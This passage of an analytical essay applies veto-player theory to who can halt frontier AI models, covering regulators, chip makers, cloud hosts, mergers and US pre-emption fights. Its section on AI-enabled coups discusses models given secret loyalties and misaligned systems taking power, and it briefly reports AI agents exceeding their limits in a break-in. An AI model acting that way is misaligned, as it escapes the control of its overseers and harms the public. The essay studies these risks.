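| Local planners and grid operators | No | No | Only by blocking a new data centre |

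Article 93 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Before that, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model and open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding, so promises like Anthropic's four commitments would become enforceable. A provider that ignores a request can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

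The Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026, seven weeks after the US shut down Fable 5, and no recall has been widely reported since. The AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission of their largest models, but they can launch without waiting for approval. Like Lutnick, the Commission can therefore interrupt a model's availability, but it must take more steps first and its power applies only in the EU.

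Italy's data protection authority has already gone through the same sequence as the US government. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The authority then set conditions, including clearer privacy information and an age check, and OpenAI met enough of them to return after four weeks. OpenAI could keep serving the rest of the world because a website can estimate which country a visitor is in far more easily than it can establish their nationality.

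China comes closest to requiring prior consent for every public release. Since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, which in practice covers most chatbots. Under a technical standard, companies prepare at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those in a test sample. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. It can also order a company to suspend a service that breaks the rules.

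Even where approval is centralised, more than one view can count. The first draft of China's rules, in April 2023, required AI-generated content to be true and accurate, which no chatbot could guarantee. The final version, issued by seven agencies in July, asked companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy. The rules also exempt organisations that develop or use AI without offering it to the public in China. A company can therefore train a frontier model and use it internally without registering it, so the approval mainly protects the government against what chatbots might tell Chinese citizens.

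California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the act gives no power to halt a model. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, which would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that removed this ban, and the remaining reporting duties take effect in January 2027, unless federal law overrides them first.

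The strongest power a US state has over a frontier developer comes from charity law. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could bargain with OpenAI in 2025 because it needed their acceptance to restructure, just as Anthropic needed Lutnick's to restart its models. Most developers have no nonprofit parent, so they would not need the states' acceptance to restructure.

**Local permits.** Before it can be built, a new data centre usually needs planning permission, water and a grid connection, and each of the bodies in charge can refuse. Communities use these approvals to oppose projects. According to Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, local opposition blocked $18 billion of American data centre projects and delayed $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025.

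The bodies that rule on data centres decide about land, water, noise and electricity prices, so they cannot distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. They can limit a developer's future computing capacity, but they have no say over the models running in existing data centres. A refusal may not even stop construction. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a large data-centre project that would then have received city water. The developer redesigned the cooling to use far less water and pursued the same site under county rules.

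## Which of these vetoes can be bought, bypassed or replaced?

AI companies can often get around a refusal by turning to someone else, as Project Blue's developer did in Tucson. An effective veto player is one the developer cannot bypass, buy off or replace in time, and few of the possible blockers qualify.

### Counting the effective veto players

To count the veto players in a political system, Tsebelis first lists the institutions that must agree to a new law. Where the same majority always controls an institution, he replaces it with the parties that make up that majority. He then removes every player that the others absorb. If American parties were fully disciplined and one of them held the House, the Senate and the presidency, he would count one veto player in the United States instead of three.

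An analysis of veto players in frontier AI also needs to remove those that have substitutes. A government that loses a vote in the upper house usually cannot take its bill to another one, but a developer can try another cloud host if one turns it away. The table applies to a leading American developer, and its last column is a rough judgement.

| Actor | What it can stop | How fast | Substitutes | Do its interests match the developer's? |
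|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | New chip factories | Years | None | Mostly, since it earns from growth |
| TSMC | New advanced chips for almost everyone | Months | Samsung or Intel, after a year or more | Mostly, for the same reason |
| Nvidia | Deliveries to a chosen customer | Months | Other chip designers, rented chips | Yes, and it invests in developers |
| Cloud host | Work on its own machines | Minutes | Other hosts with spare capacity | Often, and some hold shares |
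| Power company | New sites | Years | The developer's own generators | Mostly |
| Developer's management | Its own training, releases and services | Hours | None for that model | Identical |
| Employees | One developer's work, if enough leave | Days | New staff, and increasingly AI | Usually |
| US Commerce Department | Models named in an export-control letter | Hours | None for the developer | Partly |
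| European Commission | Availability in the EU | Probably months | Other markets | Less often |
| Chinese internet regulator | Public services in China | Before launch | Other markets | Rarely |
| US states | No model directly | Fines come later | Not applicable | Less often |
| Local planners | One building site | Years | Another site | They have no view on the model |

The count depends on which act someone wants to stop. Suppose the aim is to take a running Anthropic model off the market next week. The chip companies, the planners and the states have no power over it, and the European and Chinese authorities reach only their own markets. No single cloud host could do it, because several offer Anthropic's models. That leaves Anthropic's management and the Commerce Department, so only two of the twelve are effective. (The department counts because, once its letter is in force, the model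 can return only if it agrees.)

More players hold a veto over a training run planned for next year on a cluster that nobody has built yet. TSMC has to make the chips, and the developer may find no other host with enough room. Nvidia also has a veto if the developer's software runs only on Nvidia's chips. The OpenAI foundation's Safety and Security Committee can block an OpenAI release, but it has no power over any other company.

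### Shared interests and payment

Microsoft owns about 27 per cent of OpenAI, so refusing to host it would be expensive. If a refusal reduced OpenAI's value by $10 billion (an invented figure), Microsoft would lose about $2.7 billion on its shares, plus its hosting fees. It would refuse only if continuing would cost it more than that, for example in fines or lost customers. Microsoft keeps its formal right to refuse, but on most questions its veto is absorbed, meaning that it would block only what the other players would already block.

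Nvidia has backed both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* (2026). Refusing to sell chips to one of them might cost Nvidia little, because the other would probably buy them. Only refusing both would slow the whole industry, but that would hurt Nvidia's sales and investments, so it has the least reason to use its veto that way.

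Payment can have the same effect as shares, even between competitors. SpaceX owns xAI, which competes with Anthropic, yet Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for data-centre capacity. At $15 billion a year, SpaceX would have a strong reason not to cut Anthropic off. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, a French report on OpenAI's dispute with SpaceX over the code editor Cursor, cites TechCrunch for the monthly figure.

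In that dispute, OpenAI dropped its own refusal to supply Cursor. It had planned to cut Cursor off because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, given that Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before, according to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*. It also ruled out giving Cursor its next model, Astra. But OpenAI extended access when the 12 November cut-off arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement. Cursor, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build, now gets the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra (Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026)).

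OpenAI says the agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use its models and their outputs. If those protections are strict, OpenAI used the threat of refusal to get better terms, as veto players often do. But neither company has published the protections or the price. TechCrunch suggested that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public, and that SpaceX hoped to gain OpenAI as a data-centre customer. Clubic treats both explanations as guesses.

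### Ownership

When a developer buys a supplier, or the reverse, two decision-makers become one, because the new owner can overrule the people who might have refused. This resembles Tsebelis's case of a disciplined party that controls every institution.

Google has gone furthest in replacing outside suppliers with its own operations. *On Labs and Fabs* (Aguirre, 2024) mapped 25 companies in the AI supply chain and rated Google's parent, Alphabet, as a frontier company in chip design, cloud computing and AI development, and Amazon as one only in cloud computing. Google can train a Gemini model on its own chips in its own data centres, so neither Nvidia nor an outside cloud provider can veto the run. It still depends on TSMC to manufacture the chips.

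SpaceX has assembled a similar chain through acquisitions. According to AI Central's *Access Revoked*, it took over xAI in February 2026, gaining the Grok models, the Colossus supercomputer and the social network X. In April it agreed a partnership with Cursor that let it either buy the company for $60 billion or pay a $10 billion break-up fee (The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*). The purchase closed in August. Cursor's founders used to decide which models their editor offered, and could have left Grok out. SpaceX now makes that decision, though it has kept other companies' models available.

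Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Hugging Face can remove a model from its site or decline to host it, which makes it one of the few companies with any influence over models whose weights are public. The deal would give that power to a company that sells more chips when more people run models. Nvidia says Hugging Face will keep working with a range of chip, cloud and AI companies.

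Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is unlikely to close before 2027, and the US Justice Department has asked whether it would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, NDTV reports. Officials have also considered whether Nvidia offered larger chip allocations to customers who bought its networking equipment and its Groq chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face*. If so, Nvidia was using its power to refuse chips to sell its other products.

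Competition authorities can therefore protect other players' vetoes by stopping mergers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares this work with the Justice Department, sued to block Nvidia's purchase of the chip designer Arm, and the deal collapsed. Aguirre writes that the FTC's main argument was that Nvidia could deny its competitors Arm's designs. The Justice Department's inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing and may still lead to nothing.

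Integration may help safety. Google's leaders can stop a Gemini model at every stage without persuading a supplier, and Aguirre suggests that a more concentrated industry might find it easier to agree on common standards. Both advantages depend on the owners wanting restraint, since nobody outside the company can insist on it.

### Removing state powers

Governments can abolish vetoes by law, and the US government has tried to abolish the states' veto over AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025, President Trump tried to reach a similar result without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365.

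Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to identify "onerous" ones and asked agencies to consider attaching conditions to grants, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. States with "onerous" laws would lose some federal broadband money.

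The US Constitution lets federal law override state law (pre-emption), but the executive order cannot do this by itself. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) and Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* both make this point. The task force has to persuade judges that a state law burdens interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal rules or violates the First Amendment's free-speech protections. Manatt considers these arguments strong in theory but fragile or untested in practice.

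Colorado was the first main target. Its 2024 AI Act covered automated decisions about people, in areas such as employment, rather than frontier models specifically. Musk's xAI sued, and the Justice Department joined the challenge in April 2026. On 27 April the court approved an agreed order that temporarily stopped the state's attorney general from enforcing the Act or any replacement passed that year. The Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) notes that the order did not invalidate the law.

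On 14 May Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed a narrower replacement for the Act before any court had ruled on the original. Federal pressure was probably not the only reason, because Polis had expressed reservations about the Act when he signed it.

Other states have not retreated. California kept its frontier AI law, and Connecticut passed a broad AI law that spring, although a technology trade group asked the governor to veto it. In September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress not to pre-empt state laws (Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026)). The FTC has proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state ones, but so far it has only asked for comments.

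Congress could pre-empt the states by passing a law. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, covers developers that use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed changing this to a federal minimum, so that stricter state laws would still apply (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)).

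The November elections made broad pre-emption of state laws harder. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A bill that overrides strict state laws would need Democratic support, and Trump can veto a bill that protects those laws. If the two sides cannot agree, the state laws remain in force.

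Federal pre-emption would mainly take away the states' power to demand information and punish violations. Neither California's nor New York's frontier law lets officials halt a model, so the states have less to lose than the size of the fight over pre-emption suggests. California came closer in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

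Technology executives may have weakened a federal check before it began. *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, a newsletter article, recounts how the White House invited AI company leaders to the signing of an order on voluntary review of new models for up to 90 days before release. Mark Zuckerberg, Musk and Trump's adviser David Sacks then intervened by phone, and the White House cancelled the ceremony by the next morning. The order Trump signed in June asked for up to 30 days. The account of the calls is the least certain part, but Trump said publicly that he disliked parts of the first version.

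### Rival suppliers and copies

A refusal matters only until the other side finds a substitute. OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, the most its contract allowed. With that much notice, a customer that needs 60 days to switch loses no service, while one that needs 120 days goes without for 44 days.

Cursor hardly needed the time, since OpenAI's models handled about 5 per cent of the editor's traffic, its chief executive, Michael Truell, said, according to The Free Press Journal. Anthropic announced the same day that it would provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Programmers could also have connected their own OpenAI accounts to the editor, according to AI Central, so even that share was partly replaceable. Similarly, the Defense Department reached an agreement with OpenAI within hours of Anthropic's deadline.

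Competitors can also copy a model through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers to many questions. Musk acknowledged in court in 2026 that xAI had used OpenAI's models to generate training data, and called this standard industry practice. OpenAI can close xAI's account, but that does not remove what xAI's models have already learned. It can prevent xAI from copying later models by keeping them from xAI, which was one effect of withholding Astra until December.

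Distillation copies a model imperfectly, and a competitor still needs chips and engineers. Published weights remove more of the obstacles, because the competitor gets the model itself.

Public weights also limit what governments achieve by shutting down one company's model. Anthropic says Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the exploit behind the Fable 5 order. That model comes from the Chinese company Moonshot, which has published the weights of earlier K2 models. An attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could perhaps have switched to Kimi.

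### Series and parallel

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) gives a way to calculate how substitutes affect a system of checks. In its model, people who evaluate projects reject some good ones and accept some bad ones, and the structure of the organisation determines how those mistakes combine.

In a hierarchy, evaluators work in series, and any one of them can stop a project. In a polyarchy, they work in parallel, deciding independently, and a project goes ahead if any one of them accepts it.

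As a made-up example, suppose each evaluator passes a harmful AI system 30 per cent of the time and a safe one 90 per cent of the time, and that evaluators make mistakes independently. If a system needs approval from both of two evaluators, a harmful one passes 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent of the time and a safe one 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent. If either approval is enough, a harmful system passes 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51 per cent of the time and a safe one 99 per cent.

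If a developer's managers, its host and a regulator must all agree before it releases a system, any one of them can block the release. But the public still faces the danger if a rival developer releases a harmful system.

Suppose four rival developers each have a similar harmful system. If each uses one screen that misses such a system 30 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one developer releases its system is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 per cent. With two independent screens, each developer has a 9 per cent chance of releasing its system, and the chance that at least one does so falls to 1 − 0.91⁴, or about 31 per cent.

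| Screens at each developer | One developer releases a harmful system | At least one of four does |
|---|---|---|
| One | 30% | 76% |
| Two, independent | 9% | 31% |
| Two, where the second copies the first half the time | 20% | 58% |
| Two, with identical errors | 30% | 76% |

A second screen adds nothing if it repeats the first one's mistakes, which can easily happen when a regulator and a host both rely on the developer's own safety report. Outsiders who investigate independently are more likely to catch something new. Researchers at Amazon and the UK's AI Security Institute got past safeguards that Anthropic had considered ready for launch, and journalists found the evidence about Unit 8200 that Microsoft's first review had missed.

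A host's veto is weaker if the developer can go to another host, even when the hosts judge independently. Suppose the developer and three possible hosts would each independently approve a harmful system 30 per cent of the time. If the developer needs only one host, at least one will accept the system 66 per cent of the time, so a harmful system passes both the developer's check and the hosts' about 20 per cent of the time. With a single host, the rate would be 9 per cent. If the developer owns its host and the host follows orders, the rate is 30 per cent.

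Extra screens block more safe systems as well as more unsafe ones. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) treats this as a trade-off between rejecting good projects and accepting bad ones. With two screens, a developer fails to release 19 per cent of its safe systems instead of 10 per cent. The public loses much less, because the chance that at least one of four developers releases a safe system remains above 99 per cent. Since the developers bear most of the loss, each has a reason to drop its second screen, especially if it thinks the others will do so.

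### One blocker for every developer

Adding more vetoes at a single developer soon stops helping. Even if one of the four had enough screens to never release anything harmful, the other three would still have one screen each. The chance of a harmful release would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, only ten points lower than before.

A single additional screen that covers all four developers does much better. If it judges each developer's system separately, the chance that at least one gets through is the 31 per cent calculated above. If it makes one decision for all four, such as whether anyone may release systems with a certain hacking ability, the chance is 0.3 × 0.76, or about 23 per cent. One blocker that covers every developer is therefore more effective than several that cover only one developer, provided that it judges independently and nobody can avoid it.

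Leaving one of the four developers out of the common screen, when it judges systems separately, raises the chance of a harmful release from 31 to 47 per cent. The Commerce Department faces this problem because its letters can stop American developers but cannot take a Chinese model off the market in China.

TSMC and ASML come closer to covering every developer, but only for future chips, and they can't tell a harmful model from a safe one. If a single blocker decides for all four developers and wrongly rejects a safe system 10 per cent of the time, each of those mistakes stops all four from releasing it.

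## Do more veto players keep power from concentrating?

A single blocker that covers every AI developer could prevent more harmful releases than many separate blockers, but whoever controlled it would have power over the whole industry. The traditional safeguard is to divide power among many people who can refuse, though how much this protects depends on what their refusal stops.

### Seizing power without other people

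People who seize a country usually need soldiers to obey them, officials to run the ministries and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these groups can refuse. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as German chancellor. Civil servants refused his orders, a general strike stopped the city, and he gave up after four days. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Many soldiers avoided using force, all 190 lawmakers present voted against martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

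No constitution gave the German strikers or the Korean soldiers a veto. They could obstruct the plan because it depended on them.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could end this dependence. They expect AI to eventually surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, controlling military systems, planning strategy, running public administration, persuading people and hacking. A leader with such AI could do without most of the people who might refuse.

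AI could concentrate power in several ways. A head of state or chief executive could replace staff with AI workers that obey no one else. Someone with access to the training process could give a model a secret loyalty, which might pass into the later models it helps to build. A few people at a leading developer could also keep the strongest systems to themselves, and if AI was speeding up its own development, even a short lead over other developers could grow much longer.

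Their proposed checks go well beyond training models to refuse to help with a coup. Developers would also ban such help in their terms of service and government contracts, audit models for secret loyalties, and protect the weights from theft. They would disclose what their models can do and give several independent groups access to the strongest ones. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. Few of these measures are vetoes in Tsebelis's sense. For example, an audit can reveal an abuse, and shared access gives other people the means to resist one.

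Buying from several suppliers protects a government if one supplier's models are secretly loyal to its chief executive, because the others' models still work for the government. But it also lets the government ignore a refusal by any one supplier, as the Defense Department did when it turned from Anthropic to OpenAI.

### How sound are the premises?

Many successful coups involve only a small part of the army, while the rest waits to see who will win. AI soldiers would add little to such a coup because few people refuse to cooperate. AI could make a bigger difference afterwards, since a ruler needs police, tax collectors and administrators for years.

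Another premise is that AI can replace the people who might refuse. Replacement is furthest along in software work, as Anthropic's figures on coding suggest. But holding a city takes people or robots on the streets, and no army is close to replacing its infantry with machines. A company or ministry that works mainly through computers could therefore lose its human check much earlier than an army.

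The argument in *AI-enabled coups*, by Davidson and his co-authors, also depends on the AI obeying whoever is seizing power. A commenter on a LessWrong post about the paper points out that a coup leader would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to control it. An attempted coup would therefore make it easier for misaligned systems, which pursue aims that nobody intended, to take power. OpenAI's agents have already exceeded their limits, in the Hugging Face break-in and again in September 2026. Unreliable AI might deter a careful plotter, but it would make a coup attempt by a reckless one more dangerous.

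Exclusive access looks unlikely if competitors stay within a few months of each other, as Amodei says American companies usually do. But OpenAI and Anthropic are now holding back advanced models for safety reasons, so only a small number of people have access to the best systems. Withholding a model may protect the public from misuse by customers while increasing the risk of misuse by the developer.

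### Which kinds of power-sharing protect democracies?

*Safeguarding Democracy* (Graham, Miller and Strøm, 2017) tested whether institutions that share political power help democracies survive. It used data on 19 features of the laws and constitutions of 180 countries. The study sorted these features into three groups using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding features that tend to occur together.

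| Type of power-sharing | Typical features | High-scoring countries |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | Compulsory grand coalitions, reserved seats and offices, mutual vetoes for groups | Bosnia, Lebanon |
| Dispersive | Regional elections, taxes, schools and police | United States, India |
| Constraining | Judicial review, secure tenure for judges, religious freedom, no military officers in the legislature | Finland, Spain |

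The study covers democracies between 1975 and 2015. It tests whether a country's institutions in one year predict that it will still hold free and fair elections five years later, controlling for income, economic growth, past breakdowns and other factors. The main analysis has 2,259 observations, each covering one country in one year.

On average, a democracy had a 4.9 per cent risk of breaking down within the next five years. An increase of one standard deviation in constraining power-sharing lowered this risk by about half, to 2.5 per cent. Inclusive and dispersive power-sharing had no significant effect across democracies as a whole.

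The results differed in countries that had ended a civil war within the past ten years. There, moving from a low level of constraining power-sharing (the 10th percentile) to a high one (the 90th) raised the chance of survival by 20.9 per cent. The same increase in inclusive power-sharing raised it by 8.3 per cent, but in dispersive power-sharing it lowered the chance by 19.7 per cent. Graham and colleagues suggest that regional governments with their own money and armed forces can more easily challenge the central government. This is a reason to be cautious about giving several rival groups their own powerful AI systems.

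The study can't prove that the institutions caused survival, because countries choose their own institutions. The five-year gap reduces the chance that a looming crisis explains both, and a further analysis using variables such as colonial history gave similar results. But the data mostly record written rules. Taiwan scores high on constraining power-sharing for the whole period from 1975, although it was under martial law until 1987.

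### Do legislative vetoes help?

Witold Henisz's Political Constraint Index comes closer to measuring veto players. It estimates how hard it is for a government to change policy, based on the number of independent institutions with a veto and which parties control them. Scores run from 0 to 1, and each additional veto usually raises the score less than the one before.

Suppose each player's ideal point falls at random on a line of length 1. The core, where no change can get everyone's consent, then has an average length of 0 with one player, 1/3 with two, 1/2 with three and 3/5 with four.

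Graham and colleagues found that legislative constraints on the executive, as measured by Henisz, had practically no effect on democratic survival. They conclude that particular constraints matter, "and not veto players more generally". This evidence is weaker than it seems because they used Henisz's measure only as a control variable, alongside a score for civil liberties. If a strong legislature helps democracy by protecting civil liberties, that benefit would appear in the estimated effect of civil liberties, not of legislative constraints.

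The *Online Appendix for "Safeguarding Democracy"* also separates 37 breakdowns by cause. Soldiers overthrew the government in 21, elected leaders seized additional power in 8 (self-coups), and civil war or violent protest accompanied the other 8. Constraining power-sharing guarded against military coups and violent breakdowns, but its effect on self-coups was not statistically significant. Inclusive power-sharing did protect against self-coups, perhaps because groups inside the government could watch each other.

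A self-coup is the closest of these to an AI developer or government misusing systems it already runs. The result therefore supports putting independent people inside the organisation, where they can see what its leaders are doing. But there are only eight cases, so one or two more could change the result.

Vetoes can also make lobbying more expensive. Scott Gehlbach and Edmund Malesky studied post-communist countries in *The Contribution of Veto Players to Economic Reform* (2010). Some businesses there profited from half-finished reforms, for example by buying goods at controlled prices and selling them at market prices. Gehlbach and Malesky argue that a business seeking a partial reform must win over every veto player, so having more veto players can help a full reform succeed. Their data supported this.

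For example, suppose a partial reform is worth 10 million dollars to a business and each veto player's support costs 4 million. The business gains 6 million with one veto player and 2 million with two, but would lose 2 million with three, so it doesn't pursue the reform. An AI company likewise has to persuade both chambers of Congress and the President to get an exemption in a new law, but only one of them to block the law.

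Gehlbach and Malesky measured the progress of economic reform, not the concentration of power. Their argument also applies poorly inside a company, where a controlling shareholder can usually replace directors who disagree rather than persuade them.

### From countries to companies

The findings about democracies carry over more easily to governments that use AI than to AI companies. A company has no general elections for its institutions to protect. Graham and colleagues excluded autocracies partly because elites there can undermine power-sharing in ways that are hard to observe. Companies have the same problem, since a chief executive can keep information from a safety committee or influence who sits on it.

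Independent courts apply better to AI companies because a company cannot dismiss the judge. The outside evaluators who work inside Anthropic are a rough counterpart to inclusion. They might notice an abuse early, but they can't stop a training run.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) applies the separation of powers more broadly. It treats some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, and proposes checks and balances among all four. It claims that AI now affects society on a scale comparable to an institution, but not that AI is conscious or a legal person. The proposal is limited to liberal democracies with market economies because it relies on institutions that can already distribute power.

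Of the four actors, AI is the least able to hold an independent position at present, because its operator can retrain it.

### When another veto breaks an alliance

Tsebelis predicts that adding a veto player never makes change easier. *Political Economy of Redistribution* (Diermeier, Egorov and Sonin, 2017) shows that it can if players without a veto are protecting each other.

In their example, five players divide ten units of wealth. A new division needs three votes, including that of player 5, who has a veto. If it passes, it becomes the status quo for the next round. Suppose players 1, 2 and 3 have three units each, player 4 has none and player 5 has one. If player 5 proposes taking wealth from players 1, 2 or 3, player 4 will vote for it, having nothing to lose, but player 5 still needs one more vote. Players 1, 2 and 3 all refuse, because each expects to lose wealth next if one of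 the others does. The division is stable even though none of the three has a veto.

If player 1 also receives a veto, nobody can take anything from it without its consent, so it no longer needs the alliance. Players 1 and 5 can form a majority with player 4 and take from players 2 and 3. Raising the number of votes required from three to four also breaks the alliance, because two players without a veto are then enough to block a change. Players 1 and 2 can protect themselves and let player 3 lose everything.

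| Rule | Players 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Player 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 5 has the only veto, three votes needed | 3, 3, 3, 0 | 1 |
| Player 1 gains a veto, three votes needed | 4, 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| Player 5 has the only veto, four votes needed | 3, 3, 0, 0 | 4 |

The second and third rows each show one possible result. After player 1 gains a veto, players 1 and 5 could also end up with all ten units between them.

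In a hypothetical case, five laboratories share a public computing cluster and vote each year on how to divide its capacity. The laboratory that runs the cluster has a veto. Three smaller laboratories with equal shares would have a reason to defend each other's shares. If the government guaranteed one of them its share, that laboratory could join the operator in taking capacity from the other two. Similarly, a developer that secured an exemption from government controls might stop helping its competitors resist those controls.

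The analogy is weaker for the AI industry as a whole, because developers don't vote on how to divide each other's resources. Total computing capacity also grows, whereas the model's total is fixed. When that total is ten units, each player must value a payoff in the next round at more than about 92 per cent of the same payoff now. Executives who expect to be overtaken within months may not be that patient. OpenAI's quick deal with the Defense Department also suggests that competing developers were not protecting each other.

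### A lone veto player

A player with the only veto can use it to take more and more. Nunnari (2021), in *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, studies three players who repeatedly divide a fixed sum. In each round, a randomly chosen player proposes a division, which passes if the veto player and at least one other player agree. If it fails, the previous division continues.

Suppose the veto player has 40 dollars, A and B have 30 each, and everyone cares only about the current round. The veto player proposes to leave A with 30 and take B's 30, and with A's vote ends up with 70. The next time the veto player makes a proposal, B has no money left to lose and will vote yes in return for nothing, so the veto player can take A's 30 as well. Both proposals follow the rules and win a majority.

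Players who care about the future demand extra money to agree to a larger share for the veto player, because they know it will weaken them later. That slows the process, but Nunnari shows that there is always an equilibrium in which the veto player eventually gets almost everything. The veto player may even accept a smaller share for a while if that leaves another player with less, because that player's vote will then be cheaper to buy.

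Nunnari tested the theory in laboratory experiments with committees that differed in patience. The veto player's share grew gradually, faster in less patient committees, and the only stable divisions gave the veto player most of the money. Most agreements gave money only to the veto player and one partner. Participants divided a fixed sum under known rules, so the experiments are better evidence for the bargaining theory than for any forecast about governments or companies.

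Diermeier and colleagues reach a more optimistic result in a model with three players, one of whom has a veto. A division is stable whenever the two players without a veto have equal shares, because they protect each other. Nunnari finds that this protection may fail when the players can divide the money as finely as they like, or when the order of proposals affects the outcome. An alliance of players without vetoes therefore seems a fragile defence against a player who has one.

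If a government had to approve every agreement on how two developers and its own agencies share a national computing reserve, it could each year win over the developer willing to accept less and move some of the other's share to its agencies. In Nunnari's model, letting the veto player make fewer proposals slows this shift in its favor but does not prevent it. If the veto player can make no proposals at all, it cannot increase its initial share.

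A real government differs from Nunnari's veto player in ways that should slow its gains. Voters can replace it, a court can overrule it, and developers can build capacity outside the reserve. Voters have less control over a chip vendor, and the vendor keeps its profits. But its customers can switch to other suppliers, which Nunnari's players can't do.

### Why voters give up checks

Voters sometimes remove checks on their own leaders. In 1999 about 72 per cent of voters in a Venezuelan referendum approved a constitution that abolished the Senate, lengthened the president's term and allowed immediate re-election. Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Ragnar Torvik explain such choices in *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (2013).

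In their model, checks prevent a president from enriching himself. But a president who gains little from office values a bribe more, so a wealthy elite can buy his policies cheaply. Poor voters may prefer a president who takes a share of public money, because the elite would have to pay him much more to abandon redistribution. The model predicts this mostly in countries with weak institutions, high inequality and a well-organised elite.

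Checks on veto players complicate Gehlbach and Malesky's argument about lobbying. More veto players mean more people to pay, but checks may lower the price of each. If influencing an unchecked president costs 12 million dollars and influencing three closely checked players costs 3 million each, the lobbyist pays 3 million less with the checks.

Voters who believed that rich companies had captured AI regulators might support giving one official sweeping powers over the industry. They would accept some abuse of those powers in return for control over the companies. In the model, this bargain can work because the president still cares about his voters' welfare. It would be far riskier if AI allowed him to govern without their cooperation, since they might have no way to reverse it. The theory also fits OpenAI's 2023 revolt poorly, since nobody has suggested that the employees feared outsiders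 would bribe Altman.

### Stopping abuse or agreeing to a new rule

The evidence on democracies and the theory of veto players concern different powers. A judge who can order a government to stop an illegal act restrains whoever is in office, while a legislative chamber that must agree to new laws restrains people who want to change the law. If an operator is misusing an AI system and no law forbids it, the chamber can protect the operator by blocking a law against the misuse.

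Suppose several independent actors each have a 40 per cent chance of opposing a particular abuse. Adding more such actors makes the abuse more likely to be stopped if any one of them can stop it, but less likely if they must all agree to a new rule before anyone can.

| Number of actors | Abuse ends if any one can stop it | Abuse ends if all must agree to a new rule |
|---|---|---|
| One | 40% | 40% |
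| Two | 64% | 16% |
| Three | 78% | 6% |

The numbers are invented, and real actors often share information and interests, which would narrow the gap. Giving more people the power to stop something also leads to more mistaken refusals, as extra screens at a developer do.

The safety committee of OpenAI's foundation can stop a release, while the House and Senate can only approve or reject changes to the law. The President can veto a bill and also direct agencies to act against a company.

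Vetoes over rules still help to preserve a good rule that already exists, such as California's transparency requirements.

An official who can block an AI system to stop an abuse can also abuse that power. Lutnick's letter showed that one official could remove a developer's models from the market without waiting for a court. During a disputed election, a president could use the same power to disable systems that his opponents relied on while government agencies kept their own. Giving several people the power to stop an operator offers more protection when no single leader can dismiss them all.

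## When does deadlock favour whoever runs the system?

Deadlock favours the operator when the operator can act first and the others must all agree before they can correct it. The same problem arises in government, where courts interpret laws and agencies apply them, and lawmakers who dislike the results have to agree on a new law to change them. Political scientists have studied how much freedom this gives judges and officials, and much of what they found also applies to the companies that run frontier AI.

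### Discretion inside the core

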